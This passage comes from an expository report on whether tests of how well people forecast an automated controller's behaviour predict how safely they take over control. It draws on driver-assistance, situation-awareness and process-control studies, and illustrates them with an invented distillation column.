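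Observers followed the robots' progress quite well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time, and they noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the pushing robot learned faster later. Their comments fell into four themes: the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

Some of those comments credited the agent with goals or thoughts it did not have. One person in the first study thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. Others described it as thinking over its options or realising a mistake. The questions encouraged such answers, for instance by asking what was going on in the agent's "brain". The researchers made the wording more neutral in the second study but still asked what goals and knowledge the robot had. They never asked anyone to forecast the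 robot's next move, so the study does not show how much such beliefs affect forecasts.

Operators could face the same problem with a controller that keeps learning after installation, as the cooling controller did. An operator who saw it try an uncertain action might attribute the action to the state of the plant and expect it again the next time that state came up. Some of what the operator had learned in earlier months would also be out of date because the controller's policy had changed.

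### Drivers who meet rare situations

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, is not usually a learned controller, but researchers have followed its users over several weeks. In a 2023 report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues studied 16 drivers with little or no experience of the system. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) Each driver had four simulator sessions, about a week apart.

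Every drive contained five scenarios. Three were routine edge cases, which are fairly common situations that the system can't handle properly, such as a merging lane or a group of cyclists. For half of the drivers, the other two were rare edge cases, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes or an oncoming car in the driver's lane. The other half passed something harmless instead, such as a bridge or a row of billboards.

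After each drive, the drivers rated 54 statements about what the system does, such as whether it speeds up when a slower vehicle ahead moves out of the way, and said how sure they were. Scores could range from −30 to 15, and confident mistakes lost the most points.

| | Routine edge cases only | Routine and rare edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases met in four drives | 12 | 20 |
| Average knowledge score | 5.8 | 8.1 |
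| Average trust score | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Switched the system off at routine edge cases | 25.8% | 15.6% |

Both groups improved at about the same rate with each session, but the group that met only routine cases needed all four sessions to reach the score that the group that met rare cases had after one. The second group also reported more mental demand and effort. They knew more about the system and trusted it less, yet they switched it off less often at routine edge cases. Pradhan and colleagues could not explain why. When drivers did switch it off, the two groups handled the car equally well.

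The rare cases may not have caused the difference in knowledge because, as Pradhan and colleagues point out, the group that met them also met more edge cases in total. The groups had eight people each and first took the knowledge test after the first drive, so they may well have differed from the start. Taking the test is also closer to describing the system than to forecasting its next action. The next section covers the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), which followed new car owners for six months.

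Drivers can also forget a limit they never encounter. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people read the owner's manual for adaptive cruise control, then drove a car equipped with it on the same real route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed a power law, rising quickly at first and then more slowly, and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. But limits that drivers had read about and never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of these limits periodically.

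The drivers' trust did not fall as this knowledge faded. If a plant explains a controller's limits only once, at installation, its operators could therefore be comfortable with the controller but forget when it will hand back control.

### What normal operation leaves out

These results fit the idea that people learn from the situations they see and that normal operation includes few unusual ones. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants did best on the reaches they had watched, and Beggiato's drivers forgot limits they did not encounter on their route.

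Made-up figures for the column show how large the gap can be. Suppose five crews share the work equally, and twice a year water gets into the feed and makes the controller hand back control. Each operator is on shift for about 21,000 of the controller's moves a year but, on average, only 0.4 of these events. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, over one year and about 45% over two. After two years, the operator may forecast ordinary moves very well but have no experience of how the controller behaves when water reaches the column.

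Forecasting questions drawn at random from the plant's records would, like random freezes, mostly miss off-routine events. Longer exposure would then raise the operator's score without preparing them for the hand-back. This is one reason to score routine and off-routine questions separately, as a later section describes.

Trainers can use simulators to show operators more edge cases. The drivers in the simulator met up to 20 in four short sessions, probably far more than they would meet in ordinary driving. A plant simulator could present water in the feed every month, alongside a similar day that the controller handles well. But trainers can only include situations they think of, and a learned controller may also reach its limits in others.

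## Do people who score higher take over more safely?

A forecast score is evidence about safety only if people who do well on the test also take over well. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test score predicts the later performance it is meant to stand for. To measure it, researchers have to test people, put the same people through a takeover and compare the results. The most direct evidence comes from two University of Iowa studies of adaptive cruise control. These systems are not usually learned controllers, and the researchers mainly tested what drivers knew about the system and only partly what they expected it to do at a given moment.

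### The test and the drive

Drivers in both studies took the same written test. It began with 20 true-or-false statements, and drivers rated their confidence in each answer. Some statements were about the system's functions, such as whether it steers to keep the car in its lane (it doesn't). Others were about its limits, such as whether it correctly detects motorcycles that are not in the centre of the lane, or reacts to a traffic cone in the road (it does neither).

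The last three questions each showed a traffic scene and asked, "How might your ACC [adaptive cruise control] system behave in this situation? Why?" In one scene, Car A was going round a curve, and Car B was directly ahead of the driver's own car. Drivers got credit for realising that the system might lose track of Car A or respond to Car B instead. These questions come closest to a forecasting task, although drivers never saw what the system would have done.

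Of the 23 questions, 8 were about functions and 15 were about limits. Someone who guessed on every true-or-false question and got no points for the scenes would score about 43%.

The drive took place in a full car cab surrounded by a 360-degree screen, and it included six edge cases. In three of them the system did not respond to what was ahead:

- **Motorcycle.** The car follows another vehicle at 65 mph (105 km/h), with the system set to 70. The vehicle ahead moves left, revealing a slow motorcycle. The system ignores it and accelerates.
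- **Work zone.** At 55 mph, the vehicle ahead moves left and reveals a work zone blocking the lane.
- **Offset vehicle.** After about six minutes, the vehicle ahead drifts towards the right-hand shoulder. The system loses track of it and speeds up.

Other cars in the left lane usually made it hard to swerve, so drivers had to notice that their own car was not slowing down and then brake. In a fourth event, the system detected a slow vehicle and began to brake. The other two events involved a fast car merging ahead and a truck on a curved ramp.

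Two of the test's statements about limits nearly describe the motorcycle and the work zone in the drive, so a driver with a high score had probably already answered a question correctly about a failure they were about to face. An operator's test will seldom match a later emergency so closely. If scores don't predict takeovers under these conditions, they are unlikely to do so in a plant.

### Drivers sorted and trained into two groups

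The first study appears in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020). A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. The researchers recruited 78 drivers with varying experience of adaptive cruise control and used a screening questionnaire to divide them into two groups of 39. Both groups learned how to switch the system on and adjust it, but only one also received detailed information about what it does and where it fails. That group then averaged 93% on the test, while the other averaged 66%.

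| Event | Who switched the system off more often | Timing, among those who switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle, not detected | The higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group later |
| Work zone, not detected | No difference | Lower-scoring group later |
| Offset vehicle, not detected | No difference | Lower-scoring group later |
| Slow vehicle, detected | The higher-scoring group | No difference |

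In the three events where the system failed to respond, the lower-scoring drivers also came much closer to the obstacle. There were few collisions, but most involved this group.

In two of the three events, knowledge affected when drivers intervened but not whether they did. The researchers attributed the delay to uncertainty. A driver who knows that the system may miss a motorcycle can brake on seeing one, while a driver who doesn't know has to wait until it is clear that the car isn't slowing. On the invented distillation column, an operator who knows that the controller can't handle water in the feed could act as soon as the feed analysis changes, while one who doesn't know might watch the controller perform poorly for ten minutes first. Both operators would have intervened, so a trial that recorded only whether people took over would miss the difference.

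The higher-scoring drivers also switched the system off more often when it was already braking for the slow vehicle. This may have been sensible, because the car was closing on that vehicle quickly. In the 16-driver study, though, the better-informed drivers switched the system off less often at routine edge cases.

Knowing how a system works may also change how closely people watch the road. In *Advanced vehicle technology* (Benson, But and colleagues, 2021), 78 people drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control. Under normal conditions, those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive, but the difference shrank as drivers spent more time with the system. If the same happens to operators, training on a controller's limits could make them more watchful at first, but the effect might not last.

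Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, report that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. Experiencing the failure made their mental models more accurate but left their trust unchanged.

The Iowa result does not show that the test score itself predicts a good takeover. *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2021) describes the groups as the combined result of screening, training and exposure. The higher-scoring drivers may have had more practice taking over from cruise control, and they had heard about its limits shortly before the drive. Any of these differences could explain why they braked earlier.

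### New owners after six months

The second study, published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2022, followed people who were learning on their own, without training. The researchers recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and 37 completed the study. They took the test at the start and again after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 weeks. Each week they also reported how far they had driven with the system and whether it had done anything they didn't understand.

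| | Start | After 24 weeks | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 questions | 68.6% | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| Functions (8 questions) | 89.5% | 87.8% | 0.51 |
| Limits (15 questions) | 57.5% | 65.9% | 0.07 |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% | below 0.001 |

The owners already knew nearly all of the functions at the start, so their scores there had little room to rise. Over half a year of driving, their scores on the limits rose from about 8.6 to about 9.9 correct answers out of 15. This gain was only marginally significant, whereas their confidence clearly rose.

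The confidence figures are on a different scale from the scores. The researchers divided an average rating between 1 and 4 by 4, so somebody with no confidence would still get 25%. The owners' average rating rose from about 2.8 to 3.4. The table doesn't show that they were 84% sure and 75% right, but their confidence clearly grew faster than their knowledge.

The averages hide large differences between people. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence:

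| Group | People | Final score | Final confidence | Change in score (points) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, confident | 10 | 90.5% | 93.6% | +15.2 | +19.2 |
| High score, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | 75.0% | +25.0 | +2.8 |
| Low score, confident | 12 | 67.0% | 89.8% | −3.6 | +18.5 |
| Low score, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | 71.1% | −11.2 | +8.9 |

The 12 people who were confident but scored low are the most worrying, and they were the largest group. After six months they knew no more than at the start, and about as much as the drivers in the first study who had learned only the basics. Yet they were almost as sure of their answers as the people who knew the system best. A supervisor who asked operators how well they understood a controller would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

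The researchers formed the groups from scores on the last test, so anyone who happened to do unusually well that day was more likely to land in a high-scoring group and appear to have improved. The opposite is true of people who had a bad day. Such luck probably explains some of the difference in score changes between the owners who learned and those who did not.

At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove the simulator. Nine others could not because of the pandemic, and a technical fault ruled out one more. The edge cases and instructions were the same as in the first study. The researchers measured the time until each driver first braked or turned the wheel by more than five degrees, and compared it with the driver's final test score.

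The score did not predict response time in any of the three events where the system failed to respond. The p-values were 0.90 for the offset vehicle, 0.12 for the motorcycle and 0.89 for the work zone.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Researchers usually measure the strength of such a relationship with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a person's score doesn't help predict their performance, and at 1 or −1 it predicts it perfectly. The printed statistics for the 27 owners imply correlations, ignoring the sign, of about 0.03 for the offset vehicle and the work zone and about 0.3 for the motorcycle.

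The researchers think the sample was too small, and a calculation supports them. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With the usual two-sided threshold of p < 0.05, the smallest correlation that n people can detect with 80% power is approximately

r = tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%. The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) converts the result back to the scale of a correlation. For 27 people, 2.80 / √24 is 0.57, and tanh(0.57) is about 0.52. The study was therefore likely to detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more, which would be unusually strong for a short knowledge test and a single braking time.

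The same calculation shows how little a null result rules out. For the motorcycle, the data fit any correlation from roughly zero to 0.6 in the same direction. Even for the other two events, the data can't exclude a correlation of about 0.35. Scores did not predict response time among these 27 people, but that is not evidence that the two are unrelated.

A narrow range of scores can also hide a relationship. Height helps people play basketball, but it doesn't predict well who is best in a professional team, because nearly everybody in it is tall. The first study created a wide range by informing one group and leaving the other with the basics. The owners, however, had all learned from the same sort of everyday driving, and nearly all of them scored about the same on the function questions.

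But a narrow range of scores can't be the whole explanation. The four groups of owners had average final scores from 52% to 91%, so the standard deviation across all 37 people was at least 15 points. In the first study, the gap between the group averages of 66% and 93% gives a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and differences within each group would add to that. The owners' scores were not obviously bunched together, although the 27 who drove may have had more similar scores than the full 37.

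The source of the differences in score may matter more than their size. In the first study, participants scored higher because they had been taught about the limits that the drive then exposed. Owners could gain marks from the manual, from their own car or by guessing. Their cars also had different systems, but the researchers used one answer key for a typical system, and the simulator copied the system in a 2019 Toyota RAV4. An owner might have lost a mark for an answer that was correct for their own car, or been surprised in the simulator by a failure that their own car would not have produced.

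The order of events may also have mattered. All the owners met the motorcycle before the work zone and the offset vehicle, so it was the first time in the drive that the system failed to respond. It was also the event with the largest correlation. After seeing the system fail to respond to the motorcycle, even a driver who knew little about its limits had reason to watch it more closely. This is speculation from a single non-significant result. If it is right, it would matter for plants, where a hand-back is often the operator's first in years and no recent failure has put them on guard.

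### Why pooling brought the correlation back

The researchers then combined the owners with the 78 drivers from the first study. Now people with higher scores responded significantly faster in all three events (p = 0.05 for the offset vehicle and below 0.001 for the other two). On scores, the owners fell between the two original groups. On response times they were mostly in between as well:

| Event | Significant differences in response time |
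|---|---|
| Offset vehicle | Owners and higher-scoring group both faster than lower-scoring group |
| Motorcycle | Higher-scoring group faster than owners and lower-scoring group |
| Work zone | Higher-scoring group faster than lower-scoring group |

The pooled result is easy to misread, because a correlation can appear in combined data without existing in any of the groups. Suppose six operators of the invented column take a test and then a simulated hand-back, with these made-up results:

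| Crew | Test scores | Minutes until the first correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 60%, 66%, 72% | 5, 4, 5 |
| With extra training | 90%, 93%, 96% | 3, 2, 3 |

Within each crew, the correlation between score and time is exactly zero, and the person with the best score is no faster than the person with the worst. The strong correlation of −0.87 across all six operators comes entirely from the difference between the crews. The manager could use the scores to tell which crew had the training, but not to decide which member of a crew should be on shift during a risky run.

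The same could be true of the drivers. Pooling added 78 people, which raised the statistical power, but it also added two groups that the researchers had deliberately made different in knowledge and probably in experience. In the pooled data, drivers who had learned about the limits responded earlier than drivers who hadn't, which is good evidence for teaching limits. But the correlation doesn't show that a higher score will make a driver respond earlier than another with the same background. Testing that would require comparing scores and response times within each group or including group in the statistical model, and the researchers report neither for the pooled data.

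A smaller problem is that the statistics for the group comparisons match a sample of 117 people, but only 105 drivers in the two studies completed the simulator drive and its measurements. The exact p-values may therefore be slightly off, but the difference between the trained and untrained groups is unlikely to depend on this.

If a plant has five crews with four column operators each, a trial with all 20 could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or stronger between operators' scores and how safely they take over. Including several plants would add operators, but differences between plants in training, equipment and staffing could produce a correlation by themselves, so the analysis would have to compare operators with others at their own plant.

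### Situation awareness and performance in general

Researchers have much more data on situation awareness than on forecast scores, and the two overlap because both involve anticipating what comes next. If people with greater situation awareness perform only slightly better, forecast scores are unlikely to predict performance much more strongly.

Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten ways of measuring situation awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, which is statistically significant but modest. At that correlation, if both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the better half on awareness has about a 58% chance of being in the better half on performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The plausible range for individual results was wide, from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness may be a fairly good guide to performance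 in some settings and useless in others. Bakdash and the co-authors conclude that an intervention that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

Endsley, who devised SAGAT, reached a more favourable conclusion in a review of 243 studies. She found that freeze probes and real-time questions predicted performance about equally well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Measures taken at the end of a trial had an average correlation of 0.53.

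Much of the difference comes from which results she counted. As Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Endsley gave a paper the top mark for prediction if at least one of its results was significant, however many were not. She then averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations. She reasoned that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance, and that most researchers measure only a few kinds of performance, so she asked whether any measure of awareness in a study predicted any measure of performance.

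Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the papers using all 241 reported correlations, and the average fell to 0.29. Filtering by significance had removed just over half of the results, and 92% of all the results were below the filtered average.

This kind of filtering is especially misleading when studies are small. The typical paper had 24 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to be significant in a one-sided test. The average of the significant results must therefore be at least that high, even if the true correlation is much lower. Papers that report more results are also more likely to earn the top mark. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. With three such results, the typical number, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%, if they are independent.

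Endsley's argument about relevance is still partly right. Knowing how close the column is to flooding should help an operator prevent flooding but not fill in the shift log, so averaging the two effects would understate the value of that knowledge. However, she used the results to decide what was relevant. A plant that tests its operators could avoid this problem by writing down beforehand which questions should predict which parts of a takeover, then reporting all of those comparisons.

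*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later review by other researchers, combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and also found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The reviews consistently show a positive association but differ on whether it is strong enough for a measure of awareness to replace a measure of performance. The reanalysis by Bakdash and colleagues is the better guide on that point because it did not exclude any findings based on their results.

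If forecast scores correlated with takeover performance at 0.26, a study would need about 114 people for 80% power. With 27 new owners, the chance of a significant result in any single event would have been only about one in four. Their null result is therefore close to what one would expect if test scores predicted takeover performance as modestly as situation awareness does.

### How much depends on the person

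A test score describes a person, but how safely they take over also depends on how they are doing at the time and on what has gone wrong. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much each of these matters. In the study, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic with help from automation. For half of them, the automation separated aircraft that were on course to come too close. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs that might. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to spot and resolve themselves.

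Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the ratings from the minutes before a failure predicted how the student dealt with it. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the missed conflict when their workload was one point above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely when their fatigue was one point above. They were 1.36 times more likely to resolve it when their trust was one point above their own average. None of these ratings predicted response time in the combined data.

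About 85% of the variation in response time, and 63% of the variation in whether students resolved the conflict, was between failures for the same student rather than between students. A score that stays the same for each person can't account for changes within that person, so even a perfect test of stable skill could correlate with the response time in a single failure at no more than √0.15, or about 0.39. Some of the variation within each student must have come from differences between the six failures, so the limit might be higher for people who all face the same failure. The limit still helps explain why one written test predicted one braking time so poorly.

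Averaging each person's performance over several takeovers gives a steadier measure. With the variation that Griffiths and colleagues found, the limit for an average over six takeovers is about 0.72. Researchers testing whether a forecast score is valid should therefore give each operator several takeovers, as well as recruiting more operators.

Predictors of takeover have also been hard to reproduce. In an earlier experiment, Griffiths and colleagues found that students using the automation that resolved conflicts itself were slower to step in if their trust rose. The new experiment reproduced neither this result nor an earlier effect of fatigue. Both experiments had 102 students from the same university using that automation. Griffiths and colleagues discuss possible reasons, such as higher fatigue in the second group, but can't determine the cause. A plant should be wary of relying on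 a predictor that has worked in only one trial.

Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or ask the students to forecast the automation. They began with an hour-long task in which each student judged whether 560 pairs of aircraft would come into conflict. This tested how well the students could forecast the traffic. Comparing their scores with their later takeovers would bear directly on this question, but the task's results are not reported in this paper.

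### Speed, quality and collisions

Whether a higher score predicts a safer takeover may depend on which part of the takeover is measured. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers. Each driver faced nine combinations of traffic and a distracting memory task, and had seven seconds to avoid a collision ahead. The researchers used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure situation awareness and spare capacity (the driver's ability minus the demands of the task).

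They then trained a machine-learning model to predict each part of the takeover, first from the drivers' characteristics alone and then with awareness or spare capacity added. Drivers with higher awareness responded faster, especially in their first reflexive actions. Spare capacity had more effect on takeover quality, including the path the car took and how the drivers rated their own performance. If the same applies to operators, a forecast score might predict how soon they touch the controls after a hand-back but not how smoothly they bring the column down from 94% of its flooding rate.

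However, the drivers filled in the questionnaires after each takeover. Drivers who had just swerved safely round an obstacle might well be more likely to report having understood the situation than drivers who had nearly crashed. Part of the relationship between ratings and performance could therefore exist because performance affected the ratings. A forecasting test that people take before the takeover avoids this problem.

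Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, looked at collisions instead. In their simulator, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle eight seconds away while two faster cars approached from behind in the next lane. Of 113 drivers, 50 hit something. Afterwards, the drivers marked on a diagram which other vehicles they had seen and whether each was faster or slower than their own. The 63 who avoided a collision did slightly better (p = 0.04, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2). The drivers again did this task after the event, when a crash could have disturbed their memory.

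The researchers also tried to predict who would crash from 15 measures of age, driving experience, attention and mental abilities, all taken separately from the takeover. The best model used five of them and was right for 71% of the drivers, compared with 56% for simply predicting that nobody would crash. The researchers chose that model from 32,767 combinations by how well each predicted the same 113 drivers, so it would probably do somewhat worse with new ones. A good memory for positions helped most, followed by skill at tracking a moving target by hand and the distance driven each year. A driver could lack all three and still predict perfectly what an automated car will do.

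The type of hazard can affect a takeover more than the driver's state does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had every participant take over for a pedestrian and for a crashed vehicle, with and without a distracting task. The type of hazard had the largest influence on how people took over, with the pedestrian leading to longer and more variable manoeuvres. The distracting tasks had smaller effects on control of the car. An operator's score might likewise predict the response to a slow drift in feed quality but not to a pump failure, so one simulated hand-back is not enough to show that a test is valid.

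### Forecasting an AI and working with it

The studies so far compare knowledge or awareness with takeovers. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used forecasting itself as the test, though the task did not involve control. Participants worked with an AI that judged the nutritional content of meals. In one version, they saw the AI's explanation and forecast its answer. In the other, they made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. The researchers call forecasting a proxy task because it stands in for the work people would actually do with the AI.

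One study compared explanations that gave examples with explanations that gave a general rule. Results from the forecasting test did not predict results from the test in which people made decisions, so a designer who ran only the forecasting test could have picked the wrong explanation. People's ratings of trust and preference were no better at predicting how well they decided.

Buçinca and colleagues' question differs from the Iowa one. They asked whether forecasting results show which explanation works better, not whether the individuals who forecast best also decide best. Their participants also judged meals without time pressure and didn't have to control anything afterwards. Still, the experiment is a reason for plants to be cautious about choosing a display by forecast scores. Suppose operators of the invented column forecast the controller's next steam setting more accurately with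 display A than with display B. Display A may only make the steam setting easier to read, while display B makes it clearer that the column is running out of room. The plant would need to run hand-backs with both displays to find out which one helps operators take over.

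## What does a takeover demand that a forecasting test leaves out?

A takeover requires operators to realise, without being asked, that the controller won't be able to handle the situation, and then to run the plant themselves. In a forecasting test, somebody asks them a question and waits for the answer.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Drivers who know what their car cannot do can still expect it to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, then the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking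 at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed these 76 drivers in more detail. A person driving from the back seat simulated the automation. Sixteen drivers had read instructions and 60 had had classroom training. All knew they had to supervise the car and intervene when needed, and the examples they were given included objects in the lane. The obstacle came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest, and then disappeared behind the vehicle in front. When that vehicle pulled out, the car was about three seconds from the obstacle. It neither braked nor gave a warning.

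All the drivers who avoided the obstacle steered around it. Of those who hit it, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Requiring hands on the wheel made little difference, since 9 of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% later said they had expected the automation to act.

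Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the automation could do. In their view, a supervisor has to understand that action is needed, and looking at the road or holding the wheel doesn't guarantee that they do.

The timing of the drivers' reactions supports this account. Pipkorn and colleagues asked each driver afterwards how far they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. The 46 drivers with high trust and the 26 with low trust first looked surprised at around the same time, about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, compared with only 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver, and all 21 crashes were in the high-trust group.

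Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues applied to driving in *Great expectations* (2018). In this theory, the brain predicts its sensory input, and people respond to the difference between the prediction and the actual input. A driver following another car at a steady distance expects its image to stay the same size, and brakes if it grows. A driver who expects the automation to brake will tolerate more growth, because the gap may shrink before the automation slows the car. In an earlier experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, adaptive cruise control failed without warning, and drivers using it braked later for a slowing vehicle than drivers using ordinary cruise control.

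The test-track results have other possible explanations. Drivers who had just crashed may have reported more trust to account for the crash. Expectation alone also can't explain the crashes, because 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Most of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the 30 minutes before, so a lapse in attention probably contributed, even though they were looking at the obstacle at the end.

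Still, after their training, most of the drivers could probably have answered on a written test that the car might not stop for an object in its lane. On the track they had to remember this unprompted, recognise the bag as such an object, and trust the warning over half an hour in which the car had coped with everything. Similarly, an operator of the invented distillation column might know that the controller can't handle water in the feed, but on a night shift would see only a slightly low temperature and have to think of water without a reminder.

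The experiment gives reason to doubt that people who answer correctly in a classroom will expect the same thing at the controls. It isn't an argument against testing forecasts, because the drivers did make a wrong forecast.

### Training that matched the car and training that did not

In a US study, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested 96 people in a car that could keep its speed, its following distance and its place in the lane. They set the car's lane-keeping ability to high or low and separately trained each driver to expect high or low ability, so the training was right for some drivers and wrong for others.

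The drivers used the car on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes sent text messages or watched a video. Midway through the track session, either the car began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead.

Drivers whose training had led them to expect more of the car took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, whatever the car could do, and were more likely to have them off just before the surprise. But neither the training nor the car's ability affected how quickly drivers responded. With two levels of training, two of ability and two surprises, an even split would put only 12 people in each combination, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Several drivers in every condition did not brake at all and left the cruise control to slow the car for the vehicle ahead.

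The surprise changed drivers' behaviour more broadly than the training had. Afterwards, drivers in every condition were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, although their stated trust did not change significantly.

In the first Iowa study, by contrast, drivers who had learned the system's limits responded earlier than those who had not. Their drive included several failures, while drivers in the Volvo and Virginia studies faced only one, after a long period without trouble. Instruction may work better once drivers have a reason to recall it. None of these studies was designed to test that, but a plant could try it by giving operators a simulated hand-back soon after the lesson on the controller's limits.

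### A sugar factory that people could run but not describe

So far the gap has been between knowing a limit and acting on it. Psychologists have found a similar gap between knowing how a system works and being able to control it. In the best-known demonstration, Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, a participant chose the number of workers and tried to bring output to a target. The rule, which participants didn't know, was

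output = 2 × workers − previous output,

plus a small random amount, with workers counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons.

Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the target is 9,000. A workforce of 900 would hold output at 9,000 if it were already there, but from 6,000 it gives 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons, and on the next turn 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons. Output alternates between these two figures for as long as the manager keeps the workforce at 900. A workforce of 700 or 800 would instead bring output within 1,000 tons of the target immediately.

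Practice made people better at controlling the factory but not at answering written questions about it, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. A participant could learn to hire 700 or 800 workers after an output of 6,000 without working out the rule. If plants are similar, an operator who has read extensively about a column may still be unable to hold it steady.

Later researchers challenged this interpretation that the two abilities come from separate kinds of learning. In some of these tasks, the people who controlled best even answered fewer questions correctly. The critics pointed out that a good manager keeps output close to the target and so rarely sees what happens elsewhere, while a poor one sees the factory in many different states. Two experiments supported this, finding that people who controlled better had encountered fewer kinds of change. *Can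 Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) adds that it is hard to establish whether somebody's knowledge is explicit, because a questionnaire may ask about the wrong things.

The critics' explanation may matter more for plants than the original one. When a controller keeps the column at its target, operators see only a narrow range of the column's behavior, just as good managers of the sugar factory saw only a narrow range of the factory's. They may never learn how the column behaves at 98% of the flooding rate. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* reviews research in which people who pursued a narrow goal in a new system learned less about its overall structure and were less likely to vary one thing at a time to see what it did.

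### Learning by predicting and learning by controlling

If skill at controlling a system can be separate from knowledge of it, practice at forecasting might not prepare people for control. Osman and Speekenbrink (2009) tested this in *Prediction vs. Control*. One group learned to control an outcome by adjusting several inputs. A second group watched the input patterns that the first group produced and learned to predict the outcome. The second group's task resembles that of an operator who watches a controller change the settings and forecasts what the plant will do.

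People who had learned by controlling the system had only a limited advantage over people who had learned by predicting when both groups later had to control it. In the second of two experiments, the people who had learned by predicting knew more accurately how the inputs were related to the outcome.

Osman and Speekenbrink returned to the question in *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment* (2012), using both stable and unstable systems. After a short period of familiarisation, 60 people did equally well on tests of control whether they had learned by predicting or by controlling. In a second study with 28 people, the two groups had about the same knowledge of the system, but those who had learned by controlling had an overall advantage. An editorial in the same journal, *Dynamics of decision-making*, describes the transfer as running only from control to prediction. This is a stronger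 claim than Osman and Speekenbrink make in their own summary, where they report that people's knowledge transferred successfully to both kinds of test.

Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023), in *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, found a larger asymmetry. People exchanged emoji with a simple chatbot that had four possible replies. Each reply depended on the chatbot's previous reply, which of two emoji the person sent, and chance. Tikhonov and DeDeo trained each of 210 people either to predict the chatbot's replies, to explain them or to steer it towards a chosen reply, then tested them on the other two skills. People who had learned to steer the chatbot could also predict and explain its replies. In the detailed results, learning to predict also helped people steer the chatbot, though this isn't in the abstract.

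In an earlier experiment with a less predictable version of the chatbot, people steered it fairly well even though their predictions were no better than guessing. They could choose a good response without being able to say what would happen next.

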